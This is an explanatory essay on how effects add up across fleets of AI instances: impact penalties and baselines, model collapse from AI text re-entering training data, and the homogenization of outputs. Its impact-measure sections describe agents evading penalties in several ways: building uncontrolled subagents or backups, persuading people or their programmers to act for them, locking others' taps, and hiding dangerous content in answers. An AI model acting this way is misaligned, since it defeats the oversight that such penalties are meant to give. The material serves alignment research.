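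A tolerance also can't limit the total change if each instance uses a new baseline. If the instances compared the water table with its level before the release, the eleventh garden would take the change past the tolerance of 0.001 millimeters. With a new baseline for every instance, the measured change never exceeds the tolerance.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which the AI was never switched on, has the same weakness when the designer applies it to one copy at a time, because the other 999,999 assistants are still running in that world.

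### A baseline from before the release

A fixed baseline keeps earlier changes in the penalty. If the penalty measures how far the water table is from its level before the release, it is 100 after one month and 1,200 after a year. But every instance receives this penalty, including any that left its garden dry. Not watering for the first month lowers an instance's penalty from 100 to 99.9999. An agent's choice depends on the difference between its options, which is still 0.0001, so the much larger penalty gives it no more reason to save water than before.

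The fixed baseline does reward interference. Suppose an instance shut off 100,000 of its neighbors' sprinklers. The water table would fall by 10 millimeters less, and the instance's penalty would drop by 10, which is 100,000 times the reduction it could get by leaving its own garden dry. If rain had raised the water table above its old level, the baseline would also reward the instance for pumping the water back out.

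Squaring the distance makes abstaining more worthwhile, since it now saves 0.02. But shutting off the 100,000 sprinklers would save 1,900.

In Krakovna and colleagues' sushi test, a score of 1 means the agent reached its goal and left the customer's dish alone, and 0 means it interfered. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state, so the penalty made the result worse.

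The cruder measure of how hard it is to return to the starting state did not cause interference, because the agent could not return no matter what it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. In a fleet, once one copy had made the starting state unreachable, the rest would face the same maximum penalty whether they were careful or not.

*Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, an essay on separating an agent's own effects from everyone else's, describes a dilemma that any such baseline faces. An agent held responsible for everything that happens has a reason to stop other people from acting, which is the clinginess of the title. A garden assistant of this kind might lock the neighbors' taps. An agent held responsible only for its own actions can get people to do the damage for it, so the garden assistant might persuade its owner to leave the hose running.

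The essay ends with the guess that a good solution may need something like the Shapley value, which divides a joint result by averaging how much each participant adds over every possible order of arrival. For the gardens, the Shapley value gives a penalty of 0.01 per instance, and the penalties sum to 10,000. Rustagi and Saisubramanian rule the method out because it takes too much computation for hundreds of robots. Identical instances with identical effects would simply get equal shares, but someone would still have to know the total.

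### The backup problem

The inaction baseline can also miss a change entirely, even with a linear penalty. Arbital describes two powerful AIs that have the same task and normally share the work. If either fails, the other does all of it. Each AI calculates that its own impact is close to zero, because if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly what the first had planned, yet together they have a very large impact. Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing the problem.

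A household whose assistant refuses to water the garden can ask a different AI system. Suppose 99 out of 100 households would do this. Refusing would then reduce the drop in the water table by only 0.000001 millimeters on average, instead of 0.0001. The linear penalty on each instance falls to 0.000001, and the sum over the fleet falls from 100 to 1, although the water table still drops by 100 millimeters.

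Each instance's estimate is correct if everyone else carries on as before, since one refusal would then make almost no difference. But a developer trains one policy that every copy follows, so if the policy were to refuse, all the copies would refuse at once. Households could still turn to other companies' systems, but not to another copy of the same one.

An agent could also create the backup itself. In Arbital's example, an agent builds a second agent during its first task. This doesn't count as extra impact, because the two take the same steps the first would have taken alone. When the second task begins, each has a backup and calculates its own impact as minimal.

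Arbital warns that an agent that takes later tasks into account when it decides whether to build the backup could also find other ways to reduce its impact across tasks. It might set up a system to control the weather, so that its later actions would disturb the weather less, or it might influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong later developed the idea that an agent can escape a penalty by building other agents. Naiff and Goel explain that some penalties, such as attainable utility preservation, allow this because they cover only the agent's own abilities, which may hardly change if it builds a more capable agent that it doesn't control. Building such an agent gets around a penalty on gains in ability but not one on losses, and it works only if the act of building doesn't attract a large penalty.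 An agent might also persuade a person to act for it. A measure based on the state of the world, such as a long list of variables, doesn't have this particular gap, because it makes no difference who caused the change.

### Making AIs indifferent to one another

Armstrong and Levinstein propose addressing the combined impact of many low-impact AIs by making them indifferent to one another. Elsewhere in the paper, they use the same kind of indifference to produce a large impact on purpose.

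In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, since saving the planet is a very large impact. So they imagine two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate, and Bob calculates the vertical one. Alice cares only about what would happen if Bob were switched off. In that case, the laser would lack a vertical coordinate and miss, so she can give the correct horizontal coordinate and still have a low impact. Bob reasons in the same way about Alice. But both are switched on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

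The arrangement is supposed to allow this one large effect and prevent any others. If Alice wanted to hide something dangerous in her answer, it would have to be harmless in the world where Bob is off.

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the method fails if the AIs are robots that can move around and see each other. Alice would have to act as though Bob were off while watching him work, and she might invent complicated explanations for what she saw. *High impact from low impact continued*, a later post on the same idea, points out that Alice could also build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if he is on. This would satisfy her penalty, which applies only when Bob is off. The post suggests also requiring that even a superintelligent observer studying Alice's output be unable to tell that Bob's status mattered to her, but it says this idea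 still has unresolved flaws.

Indifference does solve the backup problem. If each garden assistant calculates its impact as though no other AI existed, it can't assume that another system would water the garden anyway. The linear penalty on each instance goes back up from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and the total across all instances goes from 1 to 100. Indifference also removes any benefit an AI might get from doing half of a harmful job and counting on another AI to finish it.

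Effects still add up under a penalty on one episode. An assistant that ignores the other 999,999 assistants still waters the garden whenever the gain is larger than the penalty, λε, and this lowers the water table by 0.0001 millimeters.

Indifference weakens even the penalty for raising the square of the total. That penalty was 0.02 because the instance took the rest of the fleet into account. An indifferent instance calculates as though nothing else affected the water table, so its penalty is only 0.00000001. In the gardens where gains range up to 0.02, aware instances would water about half the gardens once they had adjusted to one another, while indifferent instances would water nearly all of them.

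In the warehouse, the remedy could remove the penalty entirely. A robot indifferent to the others plans as if it had the corridor to itself, and one robot with a large shelf doesn't keep anyone out.

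## AI-generated text that returns to training data

When an AI assistant rewrites the welcome text for a bakery's web page, its task ends once the baker has the text. The baker publishes it, and a few weeks later a crawler, a program that automatically downloads web pages, copies the page into a public archive along with billions of others. Developers filter text from such archives and train new language models on what is left. If the assistant used some phrase more often than people do, the new model will tend to overuse it too, and its users will publish more pages that contain it.

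Developers used to describe their training data openly. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed these descriptions in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively* and found that GPT-3, Llama, PaLM and other well-known language models had learned from overlapping collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. For each new version, developers usually kept their old data and added newly collected text. Since 2023 they have published far less about their training data, so although outsiders can estimate how much AI text is on the web, they can't estimate how much of it ends up in a particular model.

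### Why estimates of AI text differ

Published estimates of the AI-written share of web pages range from a tenth to a half, largely because researchers counted different pages. Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24% is a share of all crawlable pages, old and new, in every language. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over one-third. The marketing agency Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles and listicles by publication date. AI had produced most of the text in about half of the new ones, a share that has barely moved since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*.

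Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pages, of which 700 predate ChatGPT, and AI wrote 100 of the other 300. If a developer trains on the whole archive, 10% of the pages are AI-written, but if the developer already has the older pages and adds only the newer ones, 33% of the added pages are AI-written.

The share of new articles containing AI text can also stay flat while the overall share rises. If half of all new pages contained AI text every year, the share in the whole archive would keep climbing toward half as new pages were added. Visokay and colleagues found that the overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then.

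A likely reason Pew's 10% is so much lower than 24% is that the two teams used their detectors differently. Both used Open Pangram, a program that looks for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. For Pew, Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues estimated how often their detectors miss AI text and how often they flag human text, then adjusted their total for both kinds of error. Language doesn't explain the gap, because Visokay and colleagues found AI text more often on English pages than on others, so counting only English pages should have raised Pew's figure.

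Such a correction can be large. If a detector caught 60% of AI pages and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones, it would flag about 15% of the pages in an archive where the true share was 24%. In an archive with no AI text, it would still flag 1%. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT. The teams also used different criteria. Pew looked for significant signs of AI authorship, while Visokay and colleagues tried to count every page with AI-generated or AI-edited text and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text.

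The share of AI text in a training set also depends on which sites the developer prefers. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most connected ones. Pew found signs of AI text on only about 1% of pages from American universities and government bodies. A developer who favors well-known institutions will therefore collect much less AI text than one who samples the whole web evenly.

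### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Model collapse is the harm that can result from repeatedly training models on generated data. The simplest example uses a bell curve rather than a language model. A baker weighs 100 loaves and fits a bell curve to their weights by calculating the mean and variance. The baker then throws away the records, draws 100 made-up weights from the curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats the process.

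Each new curve tends to be slightly narrower than the last. The mean of the 100 weights lies in the middle of them, so they are on average a little closer to it than to the mean of the curve they came from. With n weights per generation, the expected variance is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each time. When n is 100, that factor is 0.99, and about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations. With 10,000 weights per generation, about 99% would be left after the same number of generations.

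Most runs lose more variance than this average suggests. Chance raises the variance in some generations and lowers it in others. Because these changes multiply, a few runs keep a lot of variance and pull the average up. The median run has about 13% left.

Statisticians usually correct for the shrinkage by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance of the median run still falls to about 36% of its original value after 100 generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance eventually goes to zero even with this correction. The average across runs stays constant only because a shrinking number of runs have increasingly large variances.

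Rare items can disappear from text in a similar way. Suppose one recipe in 1,000 uses chestnut flour. A sample of 500 recipes then has a 61% chance of including no recipes with chestnut flour. A model that reproduces the frequencies in a sample without chestnut flour would never suggest it, and neither would any later model trained only on that model's output.

If this continued long enough, every recipe would be the same. In *Position*, a critique of research on model collapse, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculated that the expected number of generations before that happens is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original data, a measure of their variety. They conclude that, with the amount of public text that exists, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. A rare ingredient such as chestnut flour could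 disappear from the recipes much sooner.

### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a July 2024 paper in *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

Researchers took a language model with 125 million weights and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into passages of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each one. They then trained the next generation of the model on this generated text, which was as large as the original dataset. Successive generations predicted real Wikipedia text less well than the model trained on the original articles. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with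 tails of different colors.

In another version of the experiment, Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each generation's training data, and performance fell only slightly. The version without original data still became the best known. They concluded that developers need lasting access to human-written text. They also expected an advantage for companies that had collected web text before language models generated much of it.

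The experiment had features that a developer would normally avoid. The model was very small even by 2024 standards, and in the harsher version the researchers trained each generation only on the previous generation's output. They also generated text with a method that searches for highly probable continuations, which by itself favors common wording over rare wording.

### Replacing old data or adding to them

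Web data remains available after a model is trained on it, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two procedures. In one, each model's output replaces all earlier data. In the other, the output is added to a growing collection that still contains the original data.

They could calculate the results exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose a bakery records the weight and baking time of many loaves and fits a line that predicts time from weight. The line is slightly wrong because the recorded times contain random noise. The bakery then uses the line to generate new times, adds fresh noise of the same size, and fits another line to the result.

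If the new times replace the old ones, every generation adds the same amount of expected squared error, so the tenth line has ten times the error of the first. If the data accumulate, the batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the collection when it arrives. Its noise moves the line by 1/i as much, and the squared error it adds is 1/i² as large. The total after n generations is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

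times the error of the first line. This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow.

Accumulation also gives later models more data to learn from, which alone could explain the improvement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third procedure, in which the training set grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The table gives the error under each procedure as a multiple of the first line's error.

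| Generation | Output replaces old data | Output replaces old data, set grows | Output joins old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

A larger training set slows the growth of the error, but the error stops growing only if the old data is kept. By the hundredth generation, the original measurements make up 1% of the collection, so a small and shrinking share of them can be enough to stop the growth.

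Gerstgrasser and colleagues found similar results with small language models, of 9 million to 125 million weights, trained on short children's stories. When each new model trained only on the previous model's stories, it predicted the original stories less well. When the generated stories were added to the earlier ones instead, later models did as well as the first or better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a model's output to its source data, not specifically to human writing.

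For images of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, while details such as glasses disappeared. Less common features can therefore disappear even when the average error is bounded.

### When accumulation fails

Linear regression is an unusually well-behaved case. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) looks for more general conditions under which accumulation works. It studies maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the training data most probable. Language models learn to predict text on the same principle.

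In their setting, each model adds n samples to everything collected before. They proved that if n is large enough and several standard conditions hold, the models stay close to the truth even as the original data become a vanishing fraction of the total. The most important condition is smoothness, which means that a small change in a model's parameters only slightly changes the probabilities it assigns. The required n grows very slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds.

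Without those conditions, models can collapse even if all the original data remain in the training set. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model learns this almost perfectly, but it assigns a probability of roughly 1/(4n) to values between 2 and 3, where n is the number of samples it generates. The chance that at least one sample falls in that range is about one in five, however large n is.

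Some of the available models have an extremely narrow spike of probability, which can fall exactly on the stray value. The spike makes that value so probable that maximum likelihood selects that model over better ones. As a result, the second model gives far too much probability to values that never occur in reality. One generation of synthetic data is enough to ruin it, even though half of its training data are real.

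This counterexample needs a different family of models for each n. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed a single family that eventually collapses for every n. The number of rounds before collapse can grow arbitrarily slowly with n. They call both constructions artificial and doubt that a counterexample would be possible without such abrupt changes. They think neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The counterexamples show that keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse, but they give little reason to expect sudden collapse in a language model.

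### Eight definitions of collapse

Some of the disagreement among researchers about model collapse comes from differing definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight. Three define collapse as a rise in the model's average error on real data, but they differ on whether the rise must be sharp, unlimited, or of any size. Four concern changes in what the model produces: its variety shrinks to nothing, rare cases drop out, distinct kinds of data merge or disappear, or material appears that has no counterpart in the real data. Under the remaining definition, a model collapses when extra training data no longer improve it at the expected rate.

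The regression error of 1.55 after ten generations counts as collapse if the term covers any rise in error, but not if the error has to grow without limit. Researchers have disagreed in this way about an experiment with an image generator, in which the error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

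Even the bell curve has two separate problems. It narrows, and its mean drifts randomly away from the true value. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the drifting mean causes this growth, while the narrowing adds only a limited amount.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider each definition separately and give more weight to experiments that resemble real training. They expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but consider it unclear how many and how quickly. The harm may fall mostly on smaller groups of people, whose language and circumstances are rare in the data, and would hardly affect an average over all text.

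### A continuing supply of human text

Most of these calculations assume that people write nothing new after the first generation. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, by Wang, Niu and Li (2026), instead assumes that every round adds new human data along with output from the latest model. All the data accumulate, and nobody knows which of them came from people.

Let a be the share of human data in each round's new material, and let p describe how quickly the model would learn from human data alone. If p is 0.5, for example, four times as much data halves the error. Under some general assumptions, the distance between the model and the true distribution after t rounds is at most proportional to

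t^(−min(p, a))

The model therefore keeps approaching the truth for any a above zero, so the theorem rules out permanent damage. When a is larger than p, the generated text doesn't slow the rate at all. But with p at 0.5 and a at 0.1, halving this upper limit takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many rounds, so the guaranteed recovery could be far too slow to matter.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the training objective that language models normally use, so Wang and colleagues also tested a model with 125 million weights, training it for 50 rounds on passages from Wikipedia and on its own output. With no human text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its predictions of real text steadily worsened. Its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving when each round included 10% human text.

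The web still has a much larger share of human text than the experiment did. About three-quarters of crawlable pages contain no AI text, and people write roughly half of new articles. The comparison is rough because the experiment used one small model and took all its human text from Wikipedia.

The theorem also assumes that human text remains a reliable sample of what the developer wants a model to learn. If human data are skewed in a constant way, the theorem implies that the models converge to the skewed version. Wang and colleagues add that the line between human and generated text is blurring, since people increasingly draft and edit with AI. If people also begin to write more like their assistants, later models will learn some of the assistants' habits from new human text.

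### Selection and filtering

People and software usually select, edit or filter model output before it enters another model's training data. The baker might reject three drafts and publish the fourth after correcting the opening hours. Search engines then make some pages more visible than others, and developers filter what their crawlers collect. Wang and colleagues note that such steps could strengthen or weaken the loop, but their theory leaves them out. Selection and editing can also add information that the model lacked, such as the baker's correct opening hours.

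Trying to remove all AI text carries its own risk. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a game in which a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce only valid sentences that it has not seen. An opponent chooses the order of the examples and may mix in the generator's earlier output, including its mistakes.

In some versions of the game, the same number of different examples is enough for the generator to succeed with any possible language. The generator can then limit its early output and ignore any example that matches its own output, so the opponent gains nothing by repeating it. If the number of examples needed may vary with the language, repetition can make success impossible for some collections of languages where the generator could otherwise succeed. The generator can't discard everything it has already produced,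 because some of those sentences are valid and the opponent may show them only after the generator has produced them. A filter for AI text has a similar problem when a generated page contains a true statement that appears nowhere else in the training data.

### Models that learn from one another

In the experiments described so far, each model learned from its own predecessors, but the web contains text from many models. Vu and colleagues studied models that train on each other's output. They gave three copies of a model with 350 million weights different private datasets. Two datasets contained science questions and the third contained school mathematics problems. For 15 generations, each copy then trained on some mixture of its private data, public books and text that all three copies had generated.

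Copies trained without generated text did poorly on one another's tasks. When half of the training data were generated, a copy's prediction error on an unfamiliar task fell from about 3 to about 2, matching the error of the copy that specialized in that task. The copies had benefited from one another's private datasets even though nobody shared them. When all the training data were generated, errors rose.

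The improvement also made the three copies more alike, since they now performed about equally well on each task. This benefits a user who needs help with both chemistry and arithmetic. But similar convergence on one style or viewpoint could be harmful, a possibility that Vu and colleagues raise but did not test.

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) tested whether mixing text from several models protects against collapse, since different models make different errors. In more than a thousand short training runs with GPT-2, an early language model, the amount of synthetic text mattered more than its variety. When all the training data were synthetic, output from several models did slightly less damage than the same amount from one. When half of the data were real, the number of source models made no clear difference.

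The same paper describes AI text as an infection that passes from models to collections of text and back. Whether it spreads depends on a number like a disease's reproduction number, and it dies out if that number is below 1. The estimate is 2.62 in the middle scenario and above 1 in all three, but these scenarios rest on rough guesses about how often developers retrain models and remove AI text. A collection also counts as infected once its share of AI text passes a threshold, but the experiments with 10% human data suggest that models can keep improving when well over half of the text is synthetic.

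### Frontier models have kept improving

The strongest models have become much better at predicting text while AI text has spread across the web, which suggests that this text is not ruining new models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports log-perplexity, the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the original ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics.

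The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly in 2026. The post also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the way OpenAI measured perplexity may have produced the shape of the curve, though thezvi doubts this. The rapid improvement came when the web contained more AI text than ever, so the flat period does not appear to have been the start of a decline.

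These results are strong evidence against a catastrophic rise in average error, but they tell us less about rare cases. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured how well its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. A model could become much better at this while losing regional recipes or the vocabulary of a small trade. OpenAI also attributes the recent improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, so AI text might have held the models back somewhat without canceling those gains. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with AI text and one without, and compare their performance on rare material as well as on average.

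### Effects that arrive after the episode

An impact penalty on the bakery's assistant covers one rewritten page. Any effect on a language model trained on that page comes months later, in a system the assistant never touches. Simulating a few more steps is enough to predict that a vase will fall off a conveyor belt, but predicting this effect would require simulating the baker's decision to publish, the crawl, another company's filters, a training run, and what people do with the resulting model.

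Discounting would remove most of the weight of such a distant effect even if the simulation were accurate. With the factor of 0.996 per step from the off-switch example, an effect 5,000 steps away keeps about two billionths of its weight. An agent that takes one step a minute completes 5,000 steps in three and a half days, long before a crawler is likely to visit the page.

Even without discounting, one page would have a minute effect. Llama 3's training data contained about 15 trillion tokens. A welcome text of 200 tokens would be one part in 75 billion, too little to distinguish its influence from the ordinary randomness of training. The measured effect would be smaller still because the baker could ask another system for the text.

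Attainable utility preservation would not penalize this effect, however large, because a page that changes a later model does not change the assistant's own abilities. A measure based on the state of the world could include the later model, but its designers would have to specify which changes matter. Vu and colleagues found that text from other models added useful knowledge but also increased similarity, and a penalty on any change would discourage both.

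The loop also changes what later systems treat as a typical page, since they learn this from their predecessors' text. A developer could measure the accumulated change against web archives from before 2022 or a collection of text known to be written by humans.

Even with a good reference, the measurement comes late. Suppose a year passes between when a batch of pages is published and when the first model trained on them is released. At the recent rate, the share of crawlable pages with AI text would rise by another eight percentage points before anyone outside the company that trained the model could test it.

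## Outputs that become more alike

Suppose ten people each ask an AI assistant for a bedtime story, and all ten get the same good story. They are all satisfied, and nobody can detect the lack of variety by reading only one copy.

Suppose ten people each need a story, and an AI assistant offers all of them the same one. Variety can be measured as the share of the 45 possible pairs of stories that differ. It is 100% if everyone writes their own story, and it stays at 100% if one person uses the assistant's. The second user creates one matching pair, and the tenth adds nine. With five users, 10 pairs match and variety is 78%. With ten users, all the pairs match and variety is zero.

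Even a linear penalty doesn't measure the loss of variety, although in the garden example the separate penalties added up to the whole fall in the water table. The penalty for one episode compares the user's blank page with the finished story, and that difference is the same whether or not the other nine stories match it. The loss of variety depends only on how similar the stories in each pair are, so nobody can calculate it from one story alone.

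Researchers use the term "homogenization" for a fall in variety. They have looked for it in models' answers, in the work of people who use models, and on the public web. Each needs its own evidence, because similar answers from models don't necessarily make the other two less varied. People may rewrite what a model gives them, and the web could stay varied if AI made it easier to write about neglected subjects.

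### How researchers measure variety

The most common measure of how alike texts are uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Researchers average this similarity over all pairs in a set, so a higher average means less variety. Other researchers compare sequences of words or letters, or sort texts by the idea they express and count the ideas.

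These methods can give different results. Take the sentences "Time is a river that carries us off", "Time is a thief that carries us off" and "The hours flow past like a stream". The first two share seven of their eight words, so a comparison of words treats them as nearly the same, though a river and a thief are different ideas. The first and third express the same idea but have almost no words in common.

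Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but they also reflect length and format. In a pilot for the one-word census, Parikh found that an embedding measure made ernie-4.5 look like the clearest outlier in content because of its wordiness and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, it was more conformist than most models.

Counting ideas requires a person or another model to decide which texts share one. The count should also allow for some ideas being much rarer than others. A common solution is the effective number of ideas,

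exp( −Σ p ln p )

where p is the share of texts that express a given idea and the sum runs over all ideas. Ten equally common ideas give exactly 10. But one idea with 87% of the texts and thirteen others with 1% each give about 2, the same as two ideas with half the texts each. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore read this number together with the share of the most common idea.

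### Models that answer alike

That paper reexamines *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity among models. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with a chatbot. When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

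Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues used their data to compare answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and 20–32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of all pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but the answers are more alike than that alone would explain.

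The study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of the answers shows two groups, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest were scattered over many rare comparisons. They also tested newer models on twelve subjects, and the answers about time were among the least varied.

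People might not have given more varied answers, since the river is also a very old human metaphor for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three requests, but left these answers out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Other studies do compare models with people. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Moon, Green and Kushlev found in 2024 that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. Parikh compared the one-word answers with published records of what people say, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories.

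The census also avoids the problems of embeddings, because two one-word answers either match or don't. In 28 of its 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of all answers from 105 models. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Word frequency explains only part of this agreement. The favorite answer had an average share of 63%, but would have had 12% if the models had picked among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text. Models that didn't give the favorite answer mostly agreed on the runner-up. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were mustard.

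### How much agreement to expect

Whether two models' exam results seem unusually alike depends on what the analyst assumes about the questions. Suppose two models each get half of 100 questions right, and they get the same 50 right. An analyst who knows only their scores would expect independent models to be both right or both wrong on about 50 questions, so matching on all 100 looks like strong evidence of shared behavior. If the analyst instead assumes that 50 questions are so easy that every model gets them right and 50 so hard that every model gets them wrong, independent models would also match on all 100, and question difficulty would fully explain the agreement.

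Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, allowed for question difficulty when measuring agreement in real exam answers from 72 models on one test and 451 on another. This greatly reduced the excess agreement that earlier methods had found, and some pairs of models agreed less than independent models would. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of how independent models would behave can explain any pattern of agreement.

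However, the analyst usually has to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the models did not appear correlated, because any question they all missed counted as hard. The correlation appeared once the analysis included other companies' models, which disagreed with OpenAI's on some of those questions.

The combined effect of a fleet doesn't depend on why the assistants agree. A million assistants that give the same answer push their users toward it, whether they agree because the question is easy or because they share a mistake. The expected level of agreement matters for judging whether the models share a peculiarity, or whether people would have agreed less.

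### Where the convergence begins

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of requests and good answers. Later stages reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Many researchers have blamed these later stages for the loss of variety. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) measured two families of models after each stage and found that answers were already very similar after the fine-tuning on examples. Parikh also found that this stage moved models furthest toward the common one-word answers.

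Fortier and colleagues tested whether the examples cause the similarity by fine-tuning a base model with 8 billion weights on about a thousand of them. Thirty showed how to write a metaphor, but none concerned the five subjects in the test. Even so, one metaphor became clearly the most common for four of the five subjects, such as the river for time.

They then added one deliberately odd example per subject, such as a metaphor that compares time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the odd comparisons and still used a river in 48% of its metaphors about time. It adopted the odd metaphor for time only after five to seven repetitions. In contrast, an added example that used the model's existing favorite raised that comparison to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the subject. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences that the base model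 already has. If so, switching to another company's assistant may add little variety, since developers have trained their base models on overlapping text.

Changing the prompt can make outputs somewhat more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, an increase that could be due to chance.

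These averages do not show which ideas are disappearing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) sorted models' proposals for addressing climate change into 48 topics to track which became more or less prominent after the base model's later training. They found that specialized models can help preserve a broader range of topics.

### People who write with a model

The standard reference on homogenization among users is a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, in which some writers received plot ideas from an AI. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, evaluators rated the stories written with AI help as more creative, but these stories were also more similar to one another. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment with 300 plots from ten different AI personas. Stories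 based on these plots could be as varied as stories written without AI.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) tested more ways of sharing the work between people and AI. Participants wrote very short stories from three given words, or suggested explanations for strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one from the night sky. The researchers collected 50 answers for each task under each arrangement.

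People working alone proposed explanations such as aliens draining the stars' energy or an artist erasing an illusion, while the AI's three sample answers all involve dark matter. If everyone copied the AI, average quality rose the most and variety fell the most. Variety fell less when people edited the AI's draft or had the AI finish their own draft.

When the AI supplied only ideas and people did the writing, most of the loss of variety disappeared. Their explanations were more varied than those of people working alone, and their stories were only slightly less varied. Using five models and a range of personas instead of one model also increased variety in most arrangements.

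The effect of an assistant on variety depends on how many people use it. Suppose a share x of people use one. If variety is the average difference between two randomly chosen texts, it equals

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)B

H is the average difference between two texts written without the assistant, A is the average difference between two written with it, and B is the average difference between one of each kind. Suppose H is 0.6, A is 0.3 and B is 0.7, so assisted texts resemble one another but are unlike unassisted texts.

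| Share of people using the assistant | Variety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.60 |
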